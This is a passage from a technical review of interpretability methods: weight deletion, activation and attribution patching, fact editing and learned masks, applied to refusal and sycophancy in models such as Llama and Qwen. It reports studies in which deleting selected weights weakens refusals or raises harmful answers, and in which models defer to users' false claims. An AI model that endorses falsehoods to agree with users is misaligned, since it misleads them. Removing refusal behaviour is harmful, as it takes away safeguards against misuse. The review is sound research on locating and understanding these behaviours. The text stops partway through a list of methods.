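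On either reading, "the weights responsible for refusing" could refer to a set of tens of thousands of weights or one of more than a hundred million. Much of the larger set is unnecessary, since deleting only its weights in five to seven consecutive layers had nearly the same effect as deleting all of it.

Each set could still be necessary, even if the sets have no weights in common. For example, if a model has to recognize a harmful request and then begin an apology, deleting the weights for either step would stop the refusal. A deletion experiment can support the claim that removing a particular set of weights stops most refusals, but supporting the claim that refusal depends on that set alone requires a search for alternatives.

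These two sets differ in size, so they don't directly test strict uniqueness, which concerns sets of the same size. The control with the next-ranked weights for harmful answers is a closer test. Deleting that separate set of equal size also made the models less harmful, but the effect was smaller.

Low overlap between two sets of weights can't show that they affect different behaviors. Orgad and colleagues compared the sets they selected for producing harmful answers, refusing, explaining harm and recognizing it, and no pair had an IoU above 0.033. Yet deleting the weights selected for explaining harm from Qwen raised the harmfulness of its answers from 0.17 to 0.51 when the researchers supplied the first words of each answer.

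### Deferring to users and using new information

Shapira and colleagues most directly test whether the name given to a set of weights is accurate. They studied factual sycophancy, in which a model endorses a false claim because the user seems to believe it, even though the model would otherwise answer correctly. They propose that models treat a user's claim as stronger evidence than it is, whereas a common explanation is that training on human approval teaches models to please users. Under their proposal, sycophancy would be a failure of *in-context updating*, the generally useful process of revising an answer based on information in the prompt.

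They first gave multiple-choice questions to four commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. They then added a sentence endorsing a plausible wrong option to the questions that a model had answered correctly. The models adopted that option more often when the sentence cited an expert, a textbook or several independent sources than when it gave the user's own belief. The models followed the user more often than an unnamed third person, so the user's identity had some effect. When the user and a more trustworthy source endorsed different wrong options, models that changed their answer usually chose the source's option.

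If models were trying to please the user, they should defer less when the user won't see the answer. Shapira and colleagues told the models in one condition that the user would see the answer, and in another that only a factual grader would. The user's false belief changed the answers by a similar amount in both conditions. The models' answers to separate questions confirmed that they understood who would see their response.

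Models that resisted users' suggestions also resisted suggestions from credible sources. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When a credible source made the suggestion, the rates were 27% and 98%, and the suggestion was right in half of these questions. Instructions meant to reduce sycophancy lowered the adoption rates for both users and credible sources. These are correlations in behavior, so they don't show whether following users and following credible sources depend on the same weights.

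### Deleting 1,000 weights

Shapira and colleagues applied B-TAP, Orgad and colleagues' method, to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They scored weights on 512 examples in which the model had given in to a user's unsupported opinion. In half, the user endorsed a wrong option, as in "I believe the answer is C", and in the other half, the user doubted the right answer without naming another. The preservation set contained 256 general instructions and 256 factual questions with no added claim. Neither set included claims from outside sources or correct suggestions.

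They protected the 0.005% of weights in each matrix that scored highest on the preservation set. They then ranked the remaining weights in each matrix by their signed scores, converted the ranks to percentiles, and deleted the 1,000 weights with the highest percentiles in the whole model. Each matrix therefore contributes weights roughly in proportion to its size, or about 31 from each of Llama's 32 layers, so the selection can't show where in the model deference is concentrated. It may also include weights from layers that contribute little to deference and leave out weights in other layers that contribute more.

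The table shows how often the models gave in to the user before and after the deletion.

| Test | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New questions, same wording as in selection | 57.4% | 37.5% | 51.3% | 29.4% |
| New questions, more natural wording | 54.2% | 35.7% | 53.5% | 31.6% |
| Questions from a new dataset, same wording | 58.9% | 39.0% | 52.4% | 31.7% |
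| User wants a particular answer to be true | 57.7% | 38.7% | 73.6% | 36.0% |
| User pushes back after the model's answer | 84.7% | 48.6% | 38.1% | 14.8% |
| User gives an argument for a wrong answer | 89.7% | 55.4% | 72.1% | 45.5% |

Deleting random weights of similar size from the same matrices never changed these rates by more than half a point. The effect of the selected weights therefore extends beyond the questions or phrases used to choose them. It is also partial, since Llama still gave in to more than a third of the unsupported claims. In Llama, a simple instruction to avoid being overly agreeable worked better. It cut the rate in the first row to 21.8%, but also lowered trivia accuracy from 62% to 37%.

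General ability changed little. Across twelve benchmarks, Llama's largest drop was 3.2 points, on a set of science questions. Qwen's largest drops were 3.7 points on a programming test and 3.6 on academic questions. But one benchmark, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, could not have revealed damage because both models were close to guessing before the deletion.

### Which name fits the weights

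The examples used to select the weights fit more than one description. They show users influencing a model's answers, so "sycophancy weights" is a natural name, but a different description would change what else we expect deleting the weights to weaken.

| Possible name | What deletion should also weaken | What it should leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| Deferring to the user | | Influence of experts and textbooks |
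| Pleasing the user | Flattering feedback on the user's work | Influence of experts and textbooks |
| Revising an answer after a claim | Useful corrections from reliable sources | Flattering feedback |
| Using any information in the prompt | Useful corrections, and learning from examples in the prompt | |

The deletion clearly weakened the influence of reliable sources. Shapira and colleagues measured influence by the change in an answer's log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the probability of everything else. An assertion's influence is how much it raises the log-odds of the answer it names, and a doubt's influence is how much it lowers the log-odds of the answer it doubts.

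| Claim added to the prompt | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User asserts a wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| Reliable source asserts a wrong answer | 6.49 | 3.88 | 24.97 | 15.91 |
| Reliable source asserts the correct answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |
| User doubts a correct answer | 3.33 | 2.97 | 14.05 | 8.53 |
| Reliable source doubts a wrong answer | 1.84 | 1.57 | 17.20 | 11.29 |

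A useful correction multiplied the odds of the right answer by about 460 in the intact Llama, but by only about 17 after the deletion. If the model started with a 5% chance of answering correctly, the correction would raise that to about 96% before the deletion and to just under 50% after it.

By this measure, Llama lost more of its response to good corrections than of its deference to users. The influence of a reliable source's correct answer fell by 53%, while the influence of a user's wrong answer fell by 35%. In Qwen, they fell by 25% and 42%, respectively. The comparison is imperfect because corrections have to be tested on questions the model first gets wrong, and false claims on questions it first gets right. But neither model's results support the idea that the weights are used only for deference to users.

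The name "using any information in the prompt" looks too broad. Shapira and colleagues gave the models a few reviews or news articles labeled with made-up words such as "foo" and "bar", and asked them to label a new one. Llama's accuracy went from 90% to 88% on the reviews and from 42% to 43% on the articles, and Qwen's rose on both. With only 100 questions per test, a loss of five points could easily go undetected, but a loss as large as the one in useful corrections would probably have shown up.

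Flattery didn't change consistently. Llama's positive feedback on mathematical solutions rose from 47% to 57%, while its positive feedback on poems fell from 46% to 43%. Deleting random weights moved some of these scores by similar amounts. Scores barely changed on tests of whether the models validated users' feelings or accepted their framing of a personal problem. Shapira and colleagues take these results as a sign that "sycophancy" covers several behaviors with different causes.

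"Revising an answer after a claim" fits best of the four, but it doesn't fit Llama perfectly. Half of the examples used for selection involved doubt, yet deleting the weights lowered the influence of a user's doubts by only 11%. Llama's weights may have more to do with adopting an answer someone has named than with revising answers in general. In Qwen, the influence of doubts fell by 39%, about as much as the influence of assertions. The same examples and procedure may therefore have selected weights with somewhat different roles in the two models.

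### Selecting the weights again

Shapira and colleagues also checked whether different examples lead to the same 1,000 weights. They kept the procedure fixed and compared the lists in pairs.

| Weights compared with the original kind of selection | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Selected from new samples of sycophantic answers | 84.7% | 69.9% |
| Selected from answers that follow reliable sources | 38.8% | 30.2% |
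| Selected from answers that follow false claims by reliable sources | 37.5% | 28.2% |
| Selected from answers to trivia questions | 1.0% | 0.7% |

Two random sets of 1,000 weights would almost certainly have none in common. The first row shows that even the very top of a ranking, about one weight in seven million, can be stable. This was not obvious from the refusal lists, because SNIP's IoU in Llama-2-7B-chat fell from 0.42 to 0.29 as the cut-off shrank from 9% to 1%.

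Comparing 85% with 0.29 overstates the disagreement between the two studies. Converted to IoU, the values in the first row are about 0.74 for Llama and 0.54 for Qwen. The SNIP lists for refusing must have had an average pairwise IoU of at least 0.50. Shapira and colleagues also drew their new samples from the same two question datasets and the same set of phrases, which makes agreement easier than across Li and colleagues' two sources.

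About a third of the weights were selected again when the examples contained only claims from reliable sources and no user claims. Repeated selections on sycophantic answers don't match perfectly either, so the fairer comparison is with the overlap between those selections, shown in the first row. The overlap with the source-based weights is a little under half as large.

The low overlap with trivia shows that the common weights aren't simply weights for recalling facts, but some of them might help a model choose between lettered options after reading an extra sentence. The examples of deferring to users and of following sources were both multiple-choice questions that called for a single letter, while the trivia questions had open answers. The preservation set should have protected many of the weights for answering multiple-choice questions, but its questions had no extra sentence. Multiple-choice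 questions with an irrelevant remark added would be a better control than trivia.

### How the examples determine the name

B-TAP, as Shapira and colleagues used it, returns 1,000 weights for any collection of examples. Researchers choose the label "sycophancy" when they decide what the examples have in common, but the examples always share other features too. If Shapira and colleagues had started with examples involving reliable sources, they would have selected a partly overlapping set of weights and might reasonably have called them the weights for accepting evidence.

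Testing on new questions and new phrasings can't show which description of the selected weights is right. In every row of the sycophancy tests, a user still influences a model's choice among lettered options, so deleting weights for deferring to users or weights for accepting any asserted answer would give good results. Those results show that the deletion's effect isn't tied to particular sentences. The experiments with reliable sources were more informative because they changed the user, the feature specified in the description, and kept most other features the same.

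The same approach could further narrow the description of what the weights do. A prompt could mention an option without endorsing it, such as by saying that a previous reader had circled C by accident. If the intact model shifted toward C and the deletion reduced that shift, the weights would have more to do with picking up a named option than with judging a claim. For refusing, a researcher could keep the apology and remove the harm, or keep the harmful subject and ask for a news summary instead of instructions. Each test has to measure a behavior that was absent from both the calibration set and the preservation set. If the preservation set included apologies, the subtraction would have protected the weights for apologizing, so an unchanged ability to apologize would be weak evidence about what refusing normally depends on.

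## Causal tests on activations

Activation patching uses two prompts that differ in one respect. The experimenter replaces a network part's activation on one prompt with its activation on the other, rather than deleting the part, and measures how the answer changes.

### Copying an activation between prompts

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP\**, used one prompt that names the city Barcelona and another that names Beijing. Each then gives the word "Country", which the model should follow with "Spain" or "China". Testing one neuron takes four steps:

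1. Run the Barcelona prompt and record the loss on "Spain".
2. Run the Beijing prompt and save the neuron's activation at the city's name.
3. Run the Barcelona prompt again with the saved activation in place of the neuron's own. Everything later in the network recomputes as usual.
4. Subtract the first loss from the new one.

Suppose the probability of "Spain" falls from 90% to 30%. The loss rises by 1.1, so the neuron carries much of the information that the city is Barcelona and not Beijing.

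A neuron might respond to the word "Country" by making the names of all countries more likely. Its activation is the same on both prompts, so copying it changes nothing and its score is zero, but deleting it could still make the answer wrong. Conversely, a neuron that is inactive on the Barcelona prompt and active on the Beijing one can change the answer when patched, even though deleting it doesn't affect the Barcelona answer. Deleting weights shows what the model needs to produce the answer at all, whereas patching shows only what carries a particular difference between inputs.

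A good pair of prompts therefore partly replaces a preservation set, because comparing a harmful request with a closely matched harmless one excludes the parts of the model that behave identically on both, without any subtraction.

The result also depends on which run the activation is copied into. If two neurons can each produce "Spain" alone, replacing the activation of one of them in the Barcelona run has no effect. But copying either neuron's activation into the Beijing run could produce "Spain". Kramár and colleagues copied activations into the run where the behavior occurs, which tests whether the original activation was needed.

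Path patching tests a single connection. An ordinary patch changes what every later component receives from the neuron. In path patching, the experimenter passes the copied activation to only one of those components, and the others receive the original. This can show, for example, that the city's name affects the answer through a particular attention head.

### Attribution patching and SNIP

Each patch needs its own forward pass. In Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, a prompt of 1,024 tokens involves 2.7 billion neuron activations, counting each neuron once per token. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. If a is the activation on the original prompt, a′ the activation on the other prompt, and g the gradient of the loss for a, then

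change in loss ≈ (a′ − a)·g

Setting a′ to zero reduces this to −a·g. Replacing the activation with a weight gives −w·g, whose absolute value is the SNIP score. Kramár and colleagues note that earlier researchers used similar formulas for pruning.

A neuron's activation score, a·g, is also the sum of the signed scores of all the weights leaving it. For example, suppose a neuron with activation 2 feeds two outputs through weights of 0.5 and −1, and the loss rises by 3 per unit of the first output and by 1 per unit of the second. The signed scores of the two weights are 0.5 × 2 × 3 = 3 and −1 × 2 × 1 = −2, and the neuron's score is 2 × (0.5 × 3 − 1 × 1) = 1. A neuron can therefore have a small activation score even if some of its outgoing weights have large scores of opposite sign.

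### What the slope misses

Attribution patching uses only the slope, so it shares SNIP's problem with saturation. Kramár and colleagues compared its rankings with those from real patches in Pythia, a family of open language models. In the 12-billion-weight version, many of the important components that attribution patching missed were queries and keys, the vectors that determine how much attention a head gives each word. If a head already gives one word 99.97% of its attention, the slope is almost flat. A query from the other prompt might cut that share to 12%, but attribution patching would estimate a drop of about a third of a percentage point.

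AtP\*, an improved version of AtP, recomputes the attention exactly for each replaced query or key and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. This takes less compute than two extra forward passes, and it found most of the attention components that AtP missed on the Barcelona prompt.

The second repair deals with cancellation. Suppose a neuron raises the loss by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, for a true effect of 1. If the indirect effect is estimated at −10 instead of −9, the estimated total is zero and the neuron falls to the bottom of the ranking. AtP\* blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates, which makes an accidental zero less likely. This requires one backward pass per layer. Of the three badly missed neurons that this repair recovered, two had direct effects of 5 and 12 times their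 total effects, as expected from this kind of cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so the miss must have had another cause, perhaps cancellation between two indirect routes.

Kramár and colleagues worried more about missed components than about false positives, because checking each top-ranked component with a real patch takes little compute. To limit what they could have missed, they patched random subsets of the remaining components and calculated how large an undetected effect could be. Behavior studies that delete only the weights with the highest SNIP scores have no such bound on the effects of the weights they don't delete.

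Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, located most of the error further downstream. For neurons, the curvature of the whole network's response was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (correlation 0.04). They concluded that repairs at the patched component, including those in AtP\*, are incomplete. However, they did not include AtP\* in their numerical comparison, and its second repair involves later layers.

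The paper's own correction adds the curvature term for the whole change in activation, which requires one more backward pass. It can also split the change into several steps and recompute slope and curvature at each step. The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Slope only | With curvature | With curvature, five steps |
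|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |

Adding curvature in a single step doubled the error in Pythia-410M, because the change in activation was too large for any estimate made at the starting point. On factual questions, even five steps barely reduced the error. These errors also affect which components a researcher would identify as important. One GPT-2 head that detects repeated names ranked 7th by real patching, 27th by attribution patching, and 12th after the correction.

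The same calculation would help researchers tell when the sum of individual pruning scores is unreliable, though it would not rank the weights. For a deletion of 1,000 weights at once, one extra backward pass gives the sum of all the second-order terms, including the interactions between pairs.

### Pruning GPT-2 around a known circuit

Activation tests can also show what pruning does to a mechanism that researchers already understand. *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) uses the names task in GPT-2, for which earlier researchers had identified a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some of these heads, called name movers, attend to the correct name and copy it to the output. Faumi and Sumanathilaka removed 30%, 50% or 70% of the model's heads or neurons, at random or starting with those of smallest magnitude, and did not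 retrain the model.

The table shows the results at 30%. Accuracy is the share of 300 sentences in which the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing would give 50%. The gap is the average difference between the two names' logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities.

| Removed | Accuracy | Gap | Perplexity on stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.8% | 2.94 | 11.5 |
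| Neurons by magnitude | 17.7% | −2.48 | 74.6 |
| Random neurons | 35.6% | −0.90 | 102.1 |
| Heads by magnitude | 51.4% | 0.20 | 23.4 |
| Random heads | 36.4% | −0.71 | 140.1 |

Pruning neurons by magnitude left all 26 heads in place, but the model systematically predicted the wrong name. The name movers' direct contribution to the gap went from +3.58 to −1.10. One put 65% of its attention on the wrong name and 5% on the right one. The heads were still copying, but the damaged activations they received made them attend to the wrong name. By perplexity, this model was less damaged than the one with randomly pruned heads, but it did much worse on the task.

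The circuit's 26 heads survived because this form of pruning removed only neurons. Yet removing neurons outside the circuit reversed the behavior. The task contrasts one name with another, so a circuit found through such contrasts can omit a neuron that does the same necessary work for every name. A list of the weights needed for the behavior would have to include that neuron's weights.

The comparison is weaker evidence about magnitude as a score. Faumi and Sumanathilaka pruned by magnitude across the whole model but removed random neurons in equal shares from every layer, so the two models may differ in how many neurons each layer lost. They also used only one random seed. They explain the result by saying that magnitude pruning removes the largest neurons, which hold information about names and positions, but the procedure they describe removes the neurons with the smallest incoming weights.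 Perplexity rose to more than six times its original value, so it did show that the pruned model was damaged and failed only to rank the damage correctly.

More pruning made the errors less systematic. With 70% of neurons removed by magnitude, accuracy rose to 42.2% and the gap shrank to −0.69, while perplexity reached almost 19,000. Anyone who tested only the heavily pruned model would see near-random answers and miss the reversal at 30%.

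On a second task, completing a date with a later year, the neurons themselves perform much of the computation. Removing 30% of the neurons by magnitude cut accuracy from 94.0% to 0.2%, while removing 30% of heads by magnitude left it at 66.1%.

### Causal head scores as pruning scores

In *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*, Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026) used a causal test to choose which weights to prune. They switched off each attention head in turn on a few hundred reasoning problems and measured the rise in loss. They rescaled these rises to factors between 1 and 10, scored every weight in a head by multiplying its magnitude by that head's factor, and deleted the lowest-scoring weights in the model. Because this test removes heads, the factors measure how much the model's loss depends on each head, not what distinguishes two prompts.

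The table compares the method with Wanda on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which scored 79.5% on the mathematics problems and 81.1% on the science questions before pruning.

| Weights removed | Mathematics, causal | Mathematics, Wanda | Science, causal | Science, Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 71.5 | 59.5 | 74.2 | 68.7 |
| 20% | 65.4 | 72.1 | 70.8 | 43.9 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.7 | 30.1 | 8.5 |

The causal scores did better in most comparisons with 10% or 20% of weights removed, but the results look noisy. Wanda's mathematics score rose by almost 13 points when pruning increased from 10% to 20%, and it is hard to see why removing more weights would help. The 27-point gap on science at 20% is probably too large to be noise. At 50%, the causally pruned Llama collapsed, with a perplexity of 428 compared with 56 for Wanda, but in Mistral-7B-Instruct the causal scores beat Wanda on all three reasoning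 tests.

Sheth and colleagues attribute Llama's collapse to their treatment of feed-forward weights. These weights don't belong to attention heads, so each gets the average causal factor of the heads in its layer. They make up about four-fifths of the weights in Llama-3-8B's layers, so for most of the model the causal test contributed only one number per layer. Weights within a head also share a factor and differ only in magnitude. The method could suggest which heads matter for reasoning, but it provides no causal evidence about which weights inside them do. Sheth and colleagues also did not test magnitude pruning without the causal factors, so how much the factors added is unknown.

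### Contrasts, compensation and artificial activations

The result of a patch depends on the pair of prompts. A request for bomb-making instructions differs from a request for a cake recipe in danger, subject and much of the vocabulary, so a component that only tracks chemistry could carry part of the difference and look like a detector of harm. Comparing the bomb request with a question about the history of explosives would keep more of the subject constant. Whatever the pair, patching misses a component that matters in the same way for both prompts. Averaging over many pairs makes a result more general, but it can also hide a component with a large effect on only one prompt, as Kramár and colleagues observed with heads that respond to particular names.

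Later layers can also compensate for a change. Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit of "Spain", and a later head adds 2 more than usual when the first head's contribution is removed. Patching the first head then lowers the logit by only 1, which is its total effect. Its direct effect, measured with the later head held fixed, is 3. A ranking by total effect puts this head below one that contributes 2 and that no later head compensates for. A ranking by direct effect would miss every component that acts only through other components, such as a neuron at the city's name that never writes to the final position.

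The rest of a network can compensate for a damaged part within a single run, without retraining. In Faumi and Sumanathilaka's date task, a head that compares years gained influence when pruning damaged the heads after it, which they interpret as compensation. The backup heads in GPT-2 show that deleting weights can have the same problem. Replacing an activation disrupts the network less than zeroing it, but the rest of the network can still adjust.

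Patching only one direction within an activation, called a subspace patch, can mislead in a different way. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 for Barcelona and −1 for Beijing, but nothing later in the network uses it. The second is 0 for both cities, though changing it would strongly affect later layers. The model doesn't use this activation to tell the cities apart, so replacing (1, 0) with (−1, 0) has no effect. But patching only the diagonal direction, along which both coordinates rise together, gives (0, −1). The second coordinate now has a value that it has on neither prompt, and the answer changes. This seems to show where the model represents the city, but the patch created a route that the model doesn't normally use. Patching the whole activation as well would expose the error.

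### Tracing facts and editing them

If activation tests find where a model stores a fact, editing the weights there should be the best way to change that fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* using causal tracing, a form of activation patching that corrupts a prompt with noise. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", a model assigned "Seattle" a probability of 92%. Adding noise to the words "The Space Needle" reduced this to 0.1%. They then restored the original activations at one word in a few adjacent layers and measured how much of the probability returned.

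Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with six billion weights. They used ROME, a method that changes one feed-forward matrix, to make the model give a false answer. Editing worked no better at layers where tracing had found the fact than at other layers. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice, the correlation between tracing results and editing success was slightly negative, at −0.13. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

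This is partly a ceiling effect, because ROME's average success score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, including erasing a fact instead of replacing it, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Zeroing activations instead of restoring them gave similarly negative results. The link was strongest, though still weak, when the edit had to produce the right answer from the same noisy prompt that tracing uses.

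"Does Localization Inform Editing?" suggests that many layers could store a given fact and some happen to, so an edit in one layer can override what others supply. On this view, tracing shows where information travels during a run, which can differ from where editing weights can change the result. This is another reason not to infer from a successful deletion that only the selected weights would have worked.

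Later results are mixed. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In one of them, LLaDA, the layers with the strongest tracing effects were also the best to edit, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In another, Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because editing worked well across a much wider range of layers. Park and Jo compared averages for each group of layers, whereas Hase and colleagues compared individual facts, so LLaDA's result doesn't overturn the earlier one. Dream also shows that activation tests can agree with each other and still be a poor guide to where editing works. Tracing, a gradient estimate and zeroing feed-forward outputs gave almost the same pattern of layers in Dream, but all three missed much of the range where editing worked.

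*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) attributes the problem to causal tracing and attribution patching favoring components that extract a fact for the answer over the earlier ones that look it up. It argues that edits to the extraction components are less robust because the looked-up fact remains. In its comparison, edits guided by either test changed a larger share of the extraction weights than of the lookup weights. But so did editing without any localization, so the tests can't be the only cause of the imbalance.

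### From activations back to weights

*Weight Patching* compares its test, which copies weights from an instruction-trained model into the base model, with one that copies a component's activation instead.

The two tests identified largely different components for an instruction to answer in capital letters. Copying activations tended to identify attention heads in the middle layers, while copying weights tended to identify neurons in early layers. This difference would be expected if early neurons create the signal and later heads pass it on. A head that only relays the signal can have identical weights in both models, but copying its activation will still restore the signal because the activation includes the results of all earlier computation.

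Two further experiments support this reading. Tracing backward from the 20 top heads found many of the neurons that the weight test had selected, with an average overlap of about 35%. Removing the top heads badly damaged the behavior, but copying their weights into the base model restored little of it. Copying the weights of the selected neurons restored much more, though this comparison somewhat favors the neurons because they were chosen by copying weights.

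The study also measured how well a gradient estimate predicts the effect of changing weights. The estimate multiplies each weight's change between the two models by its gradient, so it is the signed score calculated for the change made by training instead of for deletion. It agreed with the exact test on 80% of the top 1,000 neurons in a model with three billion weights, 53% in one with eight billion and 49% in one with 13 billion. For the largest model, the exact test took about 20 days and the estimate took 28 seconds. Training usually changes weights by much less than deletion does, so a first-order estimate might be worse at predicting the effect of deleting whole neurons.

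Activation tests can narrow the search for weights but not complete it. If patching a neuron changes the answer, something in or before that neuron distinguishes the prompts, but the neuron's own weights may only pass that difference on. If patching has no effect, the neuron's weights may still be necessary for both prompts, or another component may have compensated.

Activation tests can also be applied to individual weights, because a weight's contribution to its row, the weight times its input, is itself an activation. An experimenter could run a harmful request while giving only the selected 1,000 weights the inputs they receive on a matched harmless request. Like adding back a weight's constant contribution after zeroing it, this would remove only what varies between the prompts. If zeroing the weights ended refusals but this replacement did not, the model would not be using those weights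 to detect that the request is harmful.

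## Learned masks and parameter decomposition

Pruning scores and most activation tests examine the parts of a network one at a time. A learned mask is found by searching for a whole set of parts at once. The researcher freezes the network's weights, attaches a switch to every weight, neuron or connection, and trains only the switches until few are on and the network still shows the behavior. SNIP starts from the same switches but measures the slope of the loss with respect to each switch only once, with all of them on, while mask training measures it again each time it adjusts the switches.

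### How training sets the switches

Let m be the value of a switch, 1 for on and 0 for off, so the network uses m·w in place of each weight w. Training looks for the switches that minimize

loss of the masked network + λ × expected share of switches not fully off

The constant λ is the price of keeping weights. A higher λ gives a smaller set and usually a higher loss.

A switch that can only be 0 or 1 has no slope, so gradient descent can't adjust it. A common solution, the hard concrete distribution, gives each switch an adjustable number θ and draws the switch's value in three steps:

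1. Draw u at random between 0 and 1.
2. Compute s = σ((ln(u/(1−u)) + θ)/β), where σ(x) = 1/(1+e^(−x)) and β is a constant.
3. Stretch s from the range 0 to 1 to the range −0.1 to 1.1, then cut off whatever falls below 0 or above 1.

With β = 2/3 and θ = 0, the switch is exactly 0 in 17% of draws, exactly 1 in 17%, and between 0 and 1 in the rest. Raising θ to 4 makes it exactly 1 in 92% of draws. The probability that a switch is not 0 is σ(θ + 2.4β), which changes smoothly with θ, so training can reduce it directly. After training, the researcher rounds every switch to 0 or 1.

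Other methods run the network with hard on-off switches but treat them as smooth when computing the gradient. Arora and Teuscher object that this biases the gradient and can leave many weights out of the search.

Mask training handles redundancy better than single scores do. In the earlier example, a response depends on two weights, either of which is nearly enough. Both weights score close to zero, so a ranking could drop both. Suppose instead that mask training adds a penalty of 0.1 to the loss for each weight it keeps. If removing both weights would raise the loss by well over 0.1, the best mask keeps one of them.

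| Weights kept | Loss | Price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.00005 | 0.2 | 0.200 |
| One | 0.0067 | 0.1 | 0.107 |
| Neither | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

The objective is lowest when exactly one weight is kept. Training can find this solution because some random draws turn both switches nearly off, where the loss is steep. The objective favors neither weight, so the starting values or the random draws determine which one is kept. Deleting that weight from the intact network would still leave the response with a probability of 99.3%. A learned mask therefore gives a set of weights that is enough for the behavior, but the set can leave out weights that contribute to the behavior and include weights the network could do without.

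### Masks on neurons and on connections

When researchers probe a model for grammar, the classifier they train on its activations may itself learn the grammar. In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) instead trained a mask and a simple output layer. They tested this on BERT for labeling parts of speech, parsing (finding which word depends on which), and finding names.

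As a control, they ran the same search on BERT with random numbers in place of its trained weights. The table gives the mask's score, with the ordinary classifier's score in parentheses.

| Task | Trained BERT | Random layers, trained word vectors | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 93.4 (90.3) | 87.5 (86.5) | 71.5 (69.2) |
| Parsing | 86.9 (76.7) | 54.3 (54.1) | 39.8 (42.8) |
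| Names | 87.9 (84.8) | 68.1 (69.4) | 30.8 (53.3) |

The masks did better than the classifier on trained BERT in every task. Cao and colleagues also conclude that masks are less able to learn a task on their own, but the evidence is mostly the last cell, since the other scores on random networks are close. For parsing, the 33-point gap between the first two columns is good evidence that the trained layers matter. For parts of speech, the gap is only six points, because a word alone often reveals its part of speech.

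The locations of the kept weights provided a second check. In trained BERT, these weights were concentrated in lower layers for parts of speech and in higher layers for names, but they were spread evenly when the layers were random.

*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) puts the switches on connections. Each component of a transformer takes as input the sum of the outputs of earlier components, and a connection, or edge, is one term in that sum. When a switch is on, the later component receives the earlier component's real output, and when it is off, it receives that component's output on a matched prompt with a different answer, as in path patching. During training, a switch can also take values in between, so a switch at 0.3 mixes 30% of the real output with 70% of the output from the matched prompt.

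Edge Pruning also has a different objective, which is to minimize the divergence between the masked model's predictions and the full model's. The masked model should therefore reproduce the full model's mistakes as well as its correct answers. The method sets a target share of edges to remove and adjusts the penalty during training to push the mask toward that target, rather than using a fixed λ.

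The table compares three ways of removing 96.6% of the edges in GPT-2 small on the names task, using 200 examples. Choosing between the two names at random would give a divergence of about 0.69.

| Method | How it selects edges | Divergence from full model | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Tests edges one by one and removes those with little effect | 0.92 | 5.2 hours |
| Edge attribution patching | Ranks all edges by a first-order estimate | 3.47 | 21 seconds |
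| Edge Pruning | Learns all switches together | 0.25 | 46 minutes |

ACDC measures each edge's effect directly instead of estimating it, but it still did much worse than the joint search. The three methods performed more similarly on two simpler tasks. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that testing edges one at a time or estimating their effects from gradients is good enough for such tasks.

They also tested Edge Pruning on two small transformers compiled from short programs, where the correct edges are known, and it recovered both circuits perfectly. But they adjusted the training settings for each program, and they describe one of those settings as tricky to choose. Someone studying a real model has no known correct circuit to check the settings against.

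Twelve runs on GPT-2 with different random seeds gave circuits of nearly the same size and accuracy, but the IoU between pairs of circuits was usually between 0.5 and 0.7. This is direct evidence that different circuits can pass the same test, as the example with two weights suggests.

The largest test used true-or-false logic puzzles on CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.9 million edges. With instructions in the prompt, a circuit of 1,041 edges scored 79%, compared with 82% for the full model. With worked examples in the prompt, a circuit of 1,464 edges scored 87%, compared with 89%. The circuits gave the same answer as the full model in only about 90% of cases, so they differ from it more than the accuracy scores suggest. Each search took about 35 hours on 32 H100 processors.

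### Finding planted answers

In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) tested learned masks against simpler methods on a problem with a known answer. They took definitions their models had never seen, all of things that became known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. For each definition, they picked a random 0.1% or 1% of the feed-forward neurons and trained only the weights leaving those neurons until the model had memorized the text. They then tested how well each method could find those neurons.

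In a second test, they used passages that models had memorized naturally, such as poems and addresses. They zeroed the neurons each method selected and measured how many tokens of the passage the model still predicted correctly and how well it remembered other passages.

The five methods were:

- **Activations:** score neurons by how active they are.
- **Integrated gradients:** multiply a neuron's activation by its gradient, averaged over 20 steps between zero and the actual activation.
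- **Zero-Out:** delete each neuron separately and measure the effect.
- **Slimming:** learn a mask with values between 0 and 1.
- **Hard Concrete:** learn a mask with the random switches described above.

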